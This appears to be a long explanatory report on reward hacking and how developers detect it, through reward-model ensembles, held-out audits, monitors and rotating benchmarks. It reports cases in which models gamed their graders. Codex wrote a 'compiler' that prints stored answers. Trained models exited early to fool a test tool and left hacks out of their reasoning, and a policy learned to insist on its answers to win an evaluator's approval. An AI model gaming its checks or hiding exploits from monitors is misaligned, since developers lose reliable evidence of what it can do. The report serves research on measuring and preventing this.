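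The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but they often gave their highest scores to different outputs. Two of the largest models gave the same summary out of 16 the top score in 57% of cases if they shared a pretraining run, and in 40% if they didn't. The table shows the share of prompts on which an even larger reward model scored the best-of-n output, chosen by the smaller models' mean score, above an ordinary output.

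| Task | One grader | Five graders, same pretraining | Five graders, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing posts, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful assistant, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with the smallest graders, which had 220 million parameters. This table gives the larger model's average score on the assistant task as the researchers weakened the KL penalty.

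| KL penalty | One grader | Five graders, same pretraining | Five graders, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Combining reward models with different pretraining let the policy move further from its starting point before its quality fell, but did not prevent the decline. A separate AI judge that had not seen the preference data found more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

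Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that every grader rewarded. In the assistant preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On the summarizing task, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training doubled the length of the policy's summaries. When graders rewarded factual accuracy in news summaries, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Every grader in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores didn't prevent them.

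The kind of error in each experiment probably explains most of the difference. In Coste and colleagues' setup, the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so if it overrated lists, favoring lists counted as correct. The remaining errors came from small networks learning imperfectly and from flipped labels with no consistent pattern, so different seeds could lead to different errors. Human preferences have consistent biases, such as a slight taste for length. Every reward model trained on the same preferences can learn these biases and then exaggerate them on outputs unlike its training data. In the formula, $c$ is low in the first case and high in the second.

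### Averaging the graders' weights

Developers can also merge reward models into one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different settings and data orders, and averaged their corresponding weights. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a network that doesn't work. Networks that start from the same pretrained model stay close enough together that the averaged network is usually at least as accurate as its members are on average. But requiring a shared pretrained model rules out the different pretraining that made Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles most robust.

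When the reward models differ only slightly, averaging their weights gives roughly the same score as averaging their scores. Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer model to explain where the two methods differ. If a share $p$ of the reward models has learned to use some feature, averaging their scores multiplies the feature's contribution by $p$. Averaging their weights multiplies it by $p^2$, because the weights that detect the feature and the weights that reward it are each multiplied by $p$.

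In the earlier table, one grader in five gave an exploit 25 points more than the others did. If that gap came from a single feature only that grader had learned, averaging the scores adds $0.2\times25=5$ points, for a total of 7. Averaging the weights adds $0.04\times25=1$ point, for a total of 3. The excellent answer that one grader underrated would drop only from 6 to 5.2.

The researchers tested the method on summaries, with a large language model supplying the preferences. Judged by the same model, a policy trained against an average of six graders beat one trained against the best single grader 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten graders further delayed the collapse in quality but didn't raise peak quality. The averaged graders also did better than an ordinary ensemble, though the researchers could run only two members in that ensemble. In Fu, Zhao and colleagues' comparison of reward-shaping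 rules, weight averaging came third of nine methods.

Ramé and colleagues point out that if every reward model relies on length, their average will too. In their simplified model, a feature that all the reward models use has $p=1$ and keeps its full weight. Merging them also removes any disagreement that a cautious rule could have used as a warning.

### Training against a crowd of evaluators

The graders in these early experiments were tiny by current standards, and most were near copies of one another. But 2025 studies by Kim, Garg and colleagues and by Goel, Struber and colleagues, cited by Afrin and Shihab, documented correlated failures across large families of models. Using larger models from different companies may therefore not make the graders' mistakes independent.

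In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested a mixed group of evaluators. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model, on school math problems without showing it the answers. An evaluator model read each solution and was asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes".

When the model served as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as when it was trained on the true answers. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and insist that no other conclusion was logical, which made the evaluator more likely to agree.

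The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy learned to write in ways that earned high rewards from most evaluators even when the solution was wrong.

This happened under a fairly strict form of averaging, which uses the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.74. Averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of only 0.18, so one firm objection sharply lowers the combined score. The result suggests that different pretraining offers limited protection when evaluators share a general weakness, such as a tendency to agree with confident claims. It doesn't show whether taking the minimum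 or penalizing disagreement would have done better, since the researchers tested neither.

A small amount of outside information worked much better than adding evaluators. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable, and giving it on only 1% prevented most of the collapse. A persuasive style is much less useful when the evaluator can check the answer, and the problem itself gives the policy no sign of when that will happen.

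Afrin and Shihab compared the combination rules on similar problems. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five graders chose among them. On 120 test problems, the mean picked a correct answer for 12, while the minimum and the disagreement penalty each picked one for 13. The grader that had done best on separate problems picked one for 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear. For another 32 problems, at least one of the answers was correct but the mean picked a wrong one.

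Ensembles helped a little. An ensemble of five graders chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single grader, and it overrated its choices less. The small model solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so the comparison is weak evidence about stronger models.

### What a combined score loses

When the combined score is the lowest score any grader gives, adding graders makes it harder to exploit but also more likely to underrate a good answer. If each of five graders independently underrates a given good answer 5% of the time, the combined score underrates it 23% of the time. With ten graders, it does so 40% of the time.

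Unusual answers are at particular risk of being underrated, because a preference dataset may contain few examples of them. Under the standard model of preferences, a person comparing two answers that are one point apart still picks the worse one 27% of the time, so a good answer that appears in only a few comparisons can look bad by chance. Training then makes the model less likely to give it. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) describe this problem in *Sail into the Headwind* and prove that several common methods for training directly on preferences can make a model worse even when it started with the best possible policy.

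They did not study ensembles, but the minimum rule would add to this kind of error. Graders also tend to disagree most about unfamiliar outputs, so penalizing disagreement lowers the scores of both new exploits and good new ideas.

The mean loses information in a different way. In the earlier table, the scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 belonged to an excellent answer that one grader had scored too low. The same scores could belong to a program with a security hole that only one grader can detect. The program's mean score would be 6, which would rank it above the ordinary answer even though the low score was correct. Using the minimum would reject the program, but it would also reject the excellent answer.

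Choosing between these rules therefore depends on whether the dissenting grader is more reliable than the others, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Designers who know what each grader is good at can give a specialist a veto in its own field and an ordinary vote elsewhere.

### Cheaper ensembles

An ordinary ensemble has to run every grader on every output. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, measured the cost with a base model of 1.1 billion parameters:

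| Grader | Training time | Time to score 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1 hour | 0.38 seconds |
| Ensemble of four | 4 hours | 1.54 seconds |
| One model with eight experts | 1.5 hours | 0.91 seconds |
| The same experts merged | 2 hours | 0.38 seconds |

The experts are eight copies of some of the network's layers. One copy processes every token, and a router sends each token to a few of the other seven, which lets them specialize. After training, Fu and Xue average the copies into one ordinary network, giving the copy that processed every token a weight of 75%.

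Policies trained with the best merged grader reached higher gold rewards than policies trained with ordinary ensembles or averaged weights, but their gold rewards still fell after peaking. When an AI judge compared final answers, the merged grader's policy beat the policy trained on the mean of four graders 22.0% of the time, lost 17.6% of the time and tied otherwise. Another version of the merged grader did worse than the mean.

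Other designs share most of the network between graders. The design that needs the least compute runs one network with several final layers, each producing its own score. Low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen network, allow more variation between graders. They save memory, but each adapter still needs its own pass through the network. In earlier work that Fu and Xue review, ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in the final layer.

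Sharing more of the network reduces the compute an ensemble needs, but it probably also makes the graders' errors more alike. Developers can instead spend the same compute on one larger grader. On Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant task, a single grader with 770 million parameters led to a score of 1.83 at its best KL penalty. Five graders with different pretraining and 220 million parameters each (1.1 billion in total) led to a score of 1.75.

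## Evaluations kept out of training

When every grader in an ensemble makes the same mistake, combining their scores won't reveal it, but a separate measurement can, as long as training never rewards the model for doing well on it. Keeping it out of training is the strictest cap, because the measurement then has no influence on the model. In the search-ranking example, a signal with a weight of zero stayed accurate because nobody gained by gaming it, but the company couldn't use it to rank sites. Developers can still use a held-out evaluation by comparing it with the score they train on. If the training score keeps rising and the held-out score doesn't, the apparent progress probably doesn't extend beyond what the grader checks.

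### Audit tests in schools

Education researchers in the United States have made this kind of comparison since the early 1990s. States reward or penalize schools based on state test results. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which only a sample of pupils take, has few consequences for schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

Koretz (2015) explains the logic in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*. A test covers only a small part of a subject. Pupils who have learned more of the subject should also score higher on a different test of it. But teachers can raise scores on one test alone by concentrating on the topics it favors or by coaching pupils on particular kinds of question. One test-preparation book suggested memorizing common whole-number sides of right triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5, which lets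 pupils answer some questions on the Pythagorean theorem without understanding it.

Kentucky introduced a high-stakes test called KIRIS in the early 1990s. The state legislature had required the test to follow NAEP's content frameworks, which made NAEP an unusually good check on KIRIS gains. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS and not at all on NAEP. After three years, gains in fourth- and eighth-grade math were about four times as large on KIRIS as on NAEP. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

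The difference was smaller in Texas. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth graders in 1994 and 1998. Depending on the racial or ethnic group, reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on the state test, but not on NAEP. In fourth-grade math, however, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations over a similar period, well above the national trend. Math gains on the state test were larger still, but a good part of them seems to have been real.

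Kentucky's early results are far from typical. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) found that state scores across the country rose faster than NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Their results also show that small audits can be noisy. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state, grade and subject, and more than half of the variation in its two-year trends is sampling error. State tests cover nearly every pupil, and their trends correlate strongly with NAEP's once the researchers allow for error. In some cases, an estimate based on the state's trend predicts the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's own measured trend does, so a partly gamed score can still carry more information than one from a small, clean test.

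The audit test can also be wrong. Klein and colleagues quote the education researcher Robert Linn's warning that divergence "does not prove that NAEP is right". Kentucky's fourth-grade reading score on NAEP rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, with a standard error of 2.1. Over the same period, the share of pupils excluded because of disabilities or limited English rose from 3.9% to 8.9%, which could have raised the average without any improvement in teaching. Wise estimated this effect using the excluded pupils' results on KIRIS, the high-stakes test that NAEP was meant to check.

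### Hidden tests for coding agents

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that write software. It has 30 tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that it can run any number of times. These tests check features one at a time. A second set of tests, which the agent never sees, combines the features as a real user would.

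In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A hidden test might ask for all three in one query. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. Each task also comes with a reference program that passes every test, so a perfect score is possible. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

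where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

The experiments included about 2,000 runs of three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. OpenCode ran with several models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent for revisions and selected which version to develop further. Visible scores were close to perfect for nearly every combination of model and agent, while hidden scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how the outer program selected versions.

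The gap tended to be larger on larger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by 27 to 28 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests that check them individually. Size is only a rough guide to the gap, though, with an $R^2$ of 0.21 for this trend.

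The table shows four of the programs they examined.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler that Claude built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

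Codex produced the first program. It ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that recognized each test and printed the stored answer. The outer program then chose this version over the genuine compiler because it passed more visible tests.

More revisions didn't reliably help. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the runs, and the largest gaps often grew. In an earlier study by the same team, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was a program's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a full model that used the program. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100.

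### Gaming or weakness

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, arguing that a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But a program can fail the hidden tests without any reward hacking, because the task was too hard for the model that wrote it.

Much of their evidence fits this explanation. When they inspected programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, features worked separately but not together, or the program missed unusual cases. They say the database in the table was not a deliberate hack. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, as expected if the hidden tests were simply harder. In the graphics study, a program could run faster on its own without speeding up a full model, because it accounted for little of the model's running time.

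The supervised C compiler is a useful comparison because nobody had optimized it against SpecBench's visible tests, yet it still had a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from accepting invalid programs. The compiler passed over 97% of the tests on valid programs that combined several features. Its developers had relied on a test suite that contained only valid programs, so the gap reveals a requirement that both that suite and SpecBench's visible tests left out. Such a gap is worth finding, but it isn't evidence that the agent tried to pass the tests by a shortcut.

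The reason for a failure may not matter much to someone who needs a working compiler, but it matters to the developers who have to fix it. A model that games its tests needs a different reward, while a model that lacks the skill may only need more practice. The school studies partly avoid the problem of telling these causes apart by comparing gains. If hidden tests are merely harder, scores on them should be lower than scores on the visible tests before training starts. A gap that widens during training is better evidence of gaming, although it could also widen because the model learns easy features first.

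Looking for the exploit as well as the failure gives more direct evidence. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University did both in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). They trained four open models on programming problems, using a testing tool that a submission could fool in three known ways. One was to exit the program with a success signal before the tool recorded any failures. A stricter evaluator, used only for auditing, ran each solution in isolation and compared the outputs itself.

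A submission could also fail the strict evaluator for unrelated reasons, so they wrote that failing it was "not conclusive by itself". They confirmed a hack only when a submission passed the ordinary tests, failed the strict ones and contained one of the three known tricks. Khalifa and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested their Countdown models on ordinary programming problems. They showed each model up to three test cases per problem, hid the rest, and had an AI judge look for solutions that copied values from the visible tests.

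Passing a held-out evaluation isn't conclusive either. Hu and colleagues' strict evaluator used the same test cases as the tool it was checking, so programs with the expected answers written into them could pass both. The Llama model that praised its own refusals also fooled the separate judge in Arena-Hard. To detect an exploit, a held-out evaluation must not share the weakness that the model exploits in the training score.

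### How a held-out test wears out

A test can lose its value even if no training step ever uses it. Suppose developers have 20 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and each one truly answers 80% of questions correctly. They test each checkpoint on 400 questions. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{400}}=0.02$$

or 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard errors above the average. The developers will therefore report about 83.7% for a model that is no better than the other 19.

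| Equally good checkpoints compared | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

Checkpoints that answer the same questions will share some of their random error, which reduces the inflation. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the inflation for 20 checkpoints would be about 2.6 points.

Choosing by test score is still sensible when the checkpoints differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies also varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors were independent, the winner would on average be 2.6 points better than a typical checkpoint, and its score would be 2.6 points too high. Developers can keep the benefit and remove the inflation by testing the winner once on questions not used to choose it.

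Public leaderboards have the same problem when companies can choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some companies could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the best result. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the highest score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. On the usual rating scale, a model rated 50 points above another is expected to win about 57% of their comparisons.

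Some of that gain can be real if the versions differ in quality and the company releases the one that did best. But chance also helps whoever gets more attempts. In another simulation, a company with a weaker model family overtook one with a stronger family because only the first company could test privately. Readers of the leaderboard saw one score from each company and couldn't tell how many versions it had tested.

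### Limiting what each query reveals

Developers often want to consult a held-out test more than once. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *The reusable holdout*. The developers keep a training set they can study freely and a holdout they can query only through a program. For each query, such as how accurate a model is, the program calculates the answer on both sets. If the answers differ by more than a threshold, which has some random noise added, the program returns the holdout's answer, also with noise added. Otherwise, it returns the training set's answer.

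Developers therefore learn little about the holdout unless they have overfitted, that is, found a pattern in the training set that doesn't hold elsewhere. The program can reveal overfitting only a fixed number of times. The noise keeps any single holdout example from having much effect on the answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that the holdout needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of queries, as long as few of those queries uncover overfitting.

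They demonstrated the problem with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 features, none of which were related to the labels. An analyst kept features that seemed to predict the labels in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from 500 of them. No classifier could be right more than half the time on new data, but this one scored about 63% on the ordinary holdout. When the analyst could query the holdout only through the program, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

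In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a simpler rule for competitions. The leaderboard updates a team's score only if the new score beats the team's previous best by at least a set amount, and it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that amount.

This blocks an attack in which a team submits random guesses. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, for example, a team could submit 400 sets of random answers, keep the roughly 200 that score above 50%, and take a majority vote among them on each question. Each set it keeps is slightly better than chance on this test, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 64%. With the Ladder, a displayed best of 50% and a step of 6 points, there is only about a 3% chance that any of the 400 sets changes the leaderboard. If none does, the team can't tell which sets to keep.

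For $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the attack can inflate an ordinary leaderboard by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. The Ladder keeps the error in the best score below a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

even when teams base each submission on all the earlier results. Extra submissions therefore do little harm, but halving this limit takes roughly eight times as many test examples. The rule also hides real improvements that are smaller than the step.

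Both methods protect against overfitting to the particular examples in a test. They don't help if every example has the same flaw, such as being scored by a judge that confident claims can fool. The reusable holdout also needs the training and holdout answers to measure the same thing. A developer who trains on a reward model and audits with human ratings would first have to put the two on a common scale.

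### Monitors kept out of training

Developers also use monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in what a model writes or does. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI model can check this text for plans to cheat. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to avoid detection without giving up the behavior.

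Some developers have therefore kept such signals out of the reward. In 2025, OpenAI stated in the model card for its gpt-oss open models that it had put no direct optimization pressure on their reasoning text, because it wanted the text to remain useful for monitoring. Hu and colleagues likewise kept the strict evaluator out of the reward in their 2026 experiments. As training went on, more submissions passed the ordinary tests than the strict ones, and the three known tricks accounted for most of the difference. The researchers would have lost this way of measuring the problem if the strict evaluator had been in the reward.

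Keeping a monitor out of training doesn't make it reliable. Hu and colleagues rewarded the format of the models' reasoning, but they didn't reward concealing hacks or penalize disclosing them. The reasoning still left out the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of confirmed cases for the two Qwen models and nearly all confirmed cases for the Llama and Gemma models. A developer who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed most of the Llama and Gemma models' hacks.

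### What to do after a failed test

The main drawback of withholding a measurement is that training can't use it to correct the faults it reveals. None of the three tricks worked on Hu and colleagues' strict evaluator, so it would have made a better reward than the testing tool it was checking. Training on it would have removed the incentive to use the tricks. But that training would also have turned the evaluator into a proxy, and programs with memorized answers could already pass it. The developers would then have needed another audit to find those programs.

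Zhao and colleagues made the visible tests more like the hidden ones by adding tests that combined several features. They kept the original hidden tests for the final score. In the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 because the agent could now see which combinations failed. In the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. On several other tasks, it barely changed. The added tests helped when the agent could do the work but hadn't known it needed to.

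Developers whose model fails a held-out test can train on the failed cases, but those cases then stop being evidence about the next version. They can instead keep the cases secret, change something else in training and run the test again, but repeating this until a version passes is also a form of selection. If a test misses a fault in 5% of the versions that have it, and none of the changes removes the fault, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass.

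How much a pass is worth depends on how likely each change was to work:

| Chance that a change removes the fault | Share of passing versions without the fault |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 17% |

These figures assume that each attempt is independent, but a test that misses a fault once may miss it again in later versions. Either way, passing the test is weaker evidence that a fault is gone when the fault is harder to remove.

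When a model fails a test, a good compromise is to find and fix the cause without rewarding the model for its score on the test. Ignoring the failure would protect the test but leave a known fault in the model. For instance, when Baronio and colleagues found models copying existing library code, they changed the grader to give such programs no credit. Fixing the cause still feeds some information from the test back into training, but much less than rewarding the model for thousands of attempts at the test.

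Developers can also divide their held-out cases before they start, studying failures on one part and keeping the other sealed until they have chosen a final version. If they split 800 cases evenly, a model that is right 80% of the time has a sealed score with a standard error of 2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 with all 800 sealed. If the final version fails the sealed part too, they can withhold the model, or start again with fresh test items and a new sealed set.

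## Evaluations that are replaced over time

Once developers have used a sealed test, they need a new one. Some organizations plan for this by repeatedly replacing a benchmark's questions. Little then depends on any one edition, because anything a model or its developers learn about particular questions is no longer useful once those questions are replaced.

Suppose a model could answer 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but it scores 100% because its developers trained it on all the questions and answers. On a fixed benchmark, it would keep that score indefinitely. If the organizers replace a sixth of the original questions each month, the score falls by about 6.7 points a month and is back to 60% after six months. Replacing questions also limits the harm from testing many versions of a model and picking the one that scores best, since a lucky score doesn't carry over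 to new questions.

### Where the new questions come from

One approach is to replace some of the questions on a schedule. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) describe a benchmark of about 1,000 questions, many of them based on recent math competitions, news articles and datasets. They replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and don't publish new questions until a month after using them. With this schedule, the model in the example above could have trained on only five-sixths of the questions, and would have started at 93% instead of 100%.

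Evaluations can also use only material that appeared after a model's training data ended. The coding benchmark SWE-rebench takes its tasks from recent changes to public software projects. *Proof of Time* (2026) has models judge research ideas by outcomes that can't be observed until later, such as citations and awards. However, a question can be new to one model and old to another with more recent training data, so comparing the two may favor the newer model.

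Organizers can also keep the questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard but releases only sample questions. With a large enough private pool, organizers can draw a different sample for each test. If they draw 200 questions at random from a pool of 10,000, one leaked test exposes 2% of the pool, and 50 would expose about 64%. Leaks are hard to rule out, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) mentions this risk.

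Generating variants of old questions usually takes the least work. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes DyVal, which builds reasoning problems from randomly generated graphs and can adjust their complexity. A model can't memorize the answers to problems that don't exist yet, but it can learn the template, which is a real skill only if the template is broad.

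### When to keep a test secret

The idea that unpredictable tests are harder to game goes back to 1830, when the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study a whole subject if they didn't know which part the examiners would choose. Economists have since worked out when this is true.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares tests to police patrols on a road. Drivers who know where the police are slow down only there, while drivers who don't know slow down everywhere or nowhere, depending on how likely they think they are to be caught.

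For example, suppose a test covers 20 of a course's 100 topics, and knowing a tested topic is worth $10 to a pupil. If the teacher announces the 20 topics, a pupil who can learn a topic with less than $10 worth of effort learns those 20. If the teacher keeps them secret, each topic has a 20% chance of being tested, so knowing it is worth $2 on average. A pupil who needs $1 worth of effort per topic then learns all 100, while a pupil who needs $3 worth learns none. Secrecy therefore works for people who learn easily, and Lazear recommends announcing the exact requirements to those who find learning difficult.

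The same reasoning can favor concentrating enforcement when spreading it evenly would leave too little anywhere to deter anyone. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional periods of unusually heavy policing can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a case where the designer can measure everything but may want to hide how much each measurement counts. An agent divides effort between two tasks, one of which it finds easier. The designer wants both done but doesn't know which task that is.

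In one example, a software contractor divides effort between new features ($a$ units) and security ($b$ units). A unit of security work costs the contractor 25% more than a unit of feature work, and the total cost of the effort is $\frac12(a+1.25b)^2$ dollars. The client pays $22.50 per unit of effort on whichever task it measures. The contractor is somewhat averse to risk (0.01 in the paper's units) and chooses as follows.

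| What the contractor knows | Effort on features | Effort on security |
|---|---|---|
| The client will measure only features | 22.5 | 0 |
| The client will measure only security | 0 | 14.4 |
| The client will measure both and pay half the rate for each | 11.25 | 0 |
| The client will flip a coin after the work is done | 5.0 | 4.0 |

When both tasks pay the same known rate, effort on security earns no more than effort on features and costs more, so the contractor does none. With the coin flip, neglecting security would mean a 50% chance of earning nothing. Ederer and colleagues' equations give the best response to that risk. If $\lambda$ is the relative cost of the harder task, $\beta$ the rate of pay and $r$ the aversion to risk, then

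$$a+\lambda b=\frac{\beta}{1+\lambda},\qquad a-b=\frac{\log\lambda}{r\beta}$$

With these numbers, $a+1.25b=10$ and $a-b\approx1$. The contractor earns about $112 if the client measures features and $90 if it measures security, and would accept a fixed payment about 60 cents below the average of the two to avoid the gamble. Total effort is lower than when the contractor knows what the client will measure, but the client gets some work on both tasks.

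The coin flip works best only under certain conditions. If the client knew that security was the harder task, it could pay 25% more for it, and the contractor would willingly do both tasks without a coin flip. Ederer and colleagues prove that an announced scheme is also better if the client cares little about balance or if the contractor is not risk-averse enough. A contractor who was a tenth as risk-averse would put only 0.04 units of effort into security.

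This last condition limits how far the result applies to AI. A company that fears one embarrassing public score may well prepare more broadly for an unpredictable test. But standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average score and is not averse to risk. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a model to balance its effort when developers rotate the training reward.

### What happens on new and altered questions

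By 2024, there was good evidence that test questions had ended up in training data, a problem called contamination. White and colleagues cite research in which models did much worse on programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended. On older problems, their success was closely related to how often a problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Several models also seemed to have overfitted to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, judging by their results on a newly written imitation of it.

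The clearest recent evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which tested four base models, meaning models trained to continue text but not yet trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced four programming problems in order with their official solutions, including the misspelling "examble".

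The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the entire question and its reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked questions.

| Base model | HumanEval (code) leaked | OpenBookQA (science) leaked | Average score | Average without leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
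| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first to last. The adjusted score probably understates its ability, because it would have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. For example, its HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7%, which is implausibly low for a current model. The adjustment may also miss some contamination, because a model can memorize a question without reproducing it in this kind of test.

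The researchers also looked for signs that finished models had seen hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but when asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A model that knows choral music could guess plausible ranges, so a comparison with the earlier Kimi K3 is more informative. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. An AI judge identified these cases, so the exact counts are uncertain.

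Altered tasks give a more ambiguous result. DeepSWE has 113 programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its developers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered versions, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Testing a model known never to have trained on anything like DeepSWE would help separate the two explanations, because its score should fall only if the altered tasks are harder.

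### A benchmark retired for contamination

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that it released in 2024 and that became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. For at least some tasks, every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description.

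The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious faults. Many of the tests required details missing from the problem description. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which a capable programmer who hadn't seen the original fix would have had little chance of guessing. While working on that problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that the programming framework Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. On problems like this, passing depended more on having seen the answer than on skill.

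### What replacement costs

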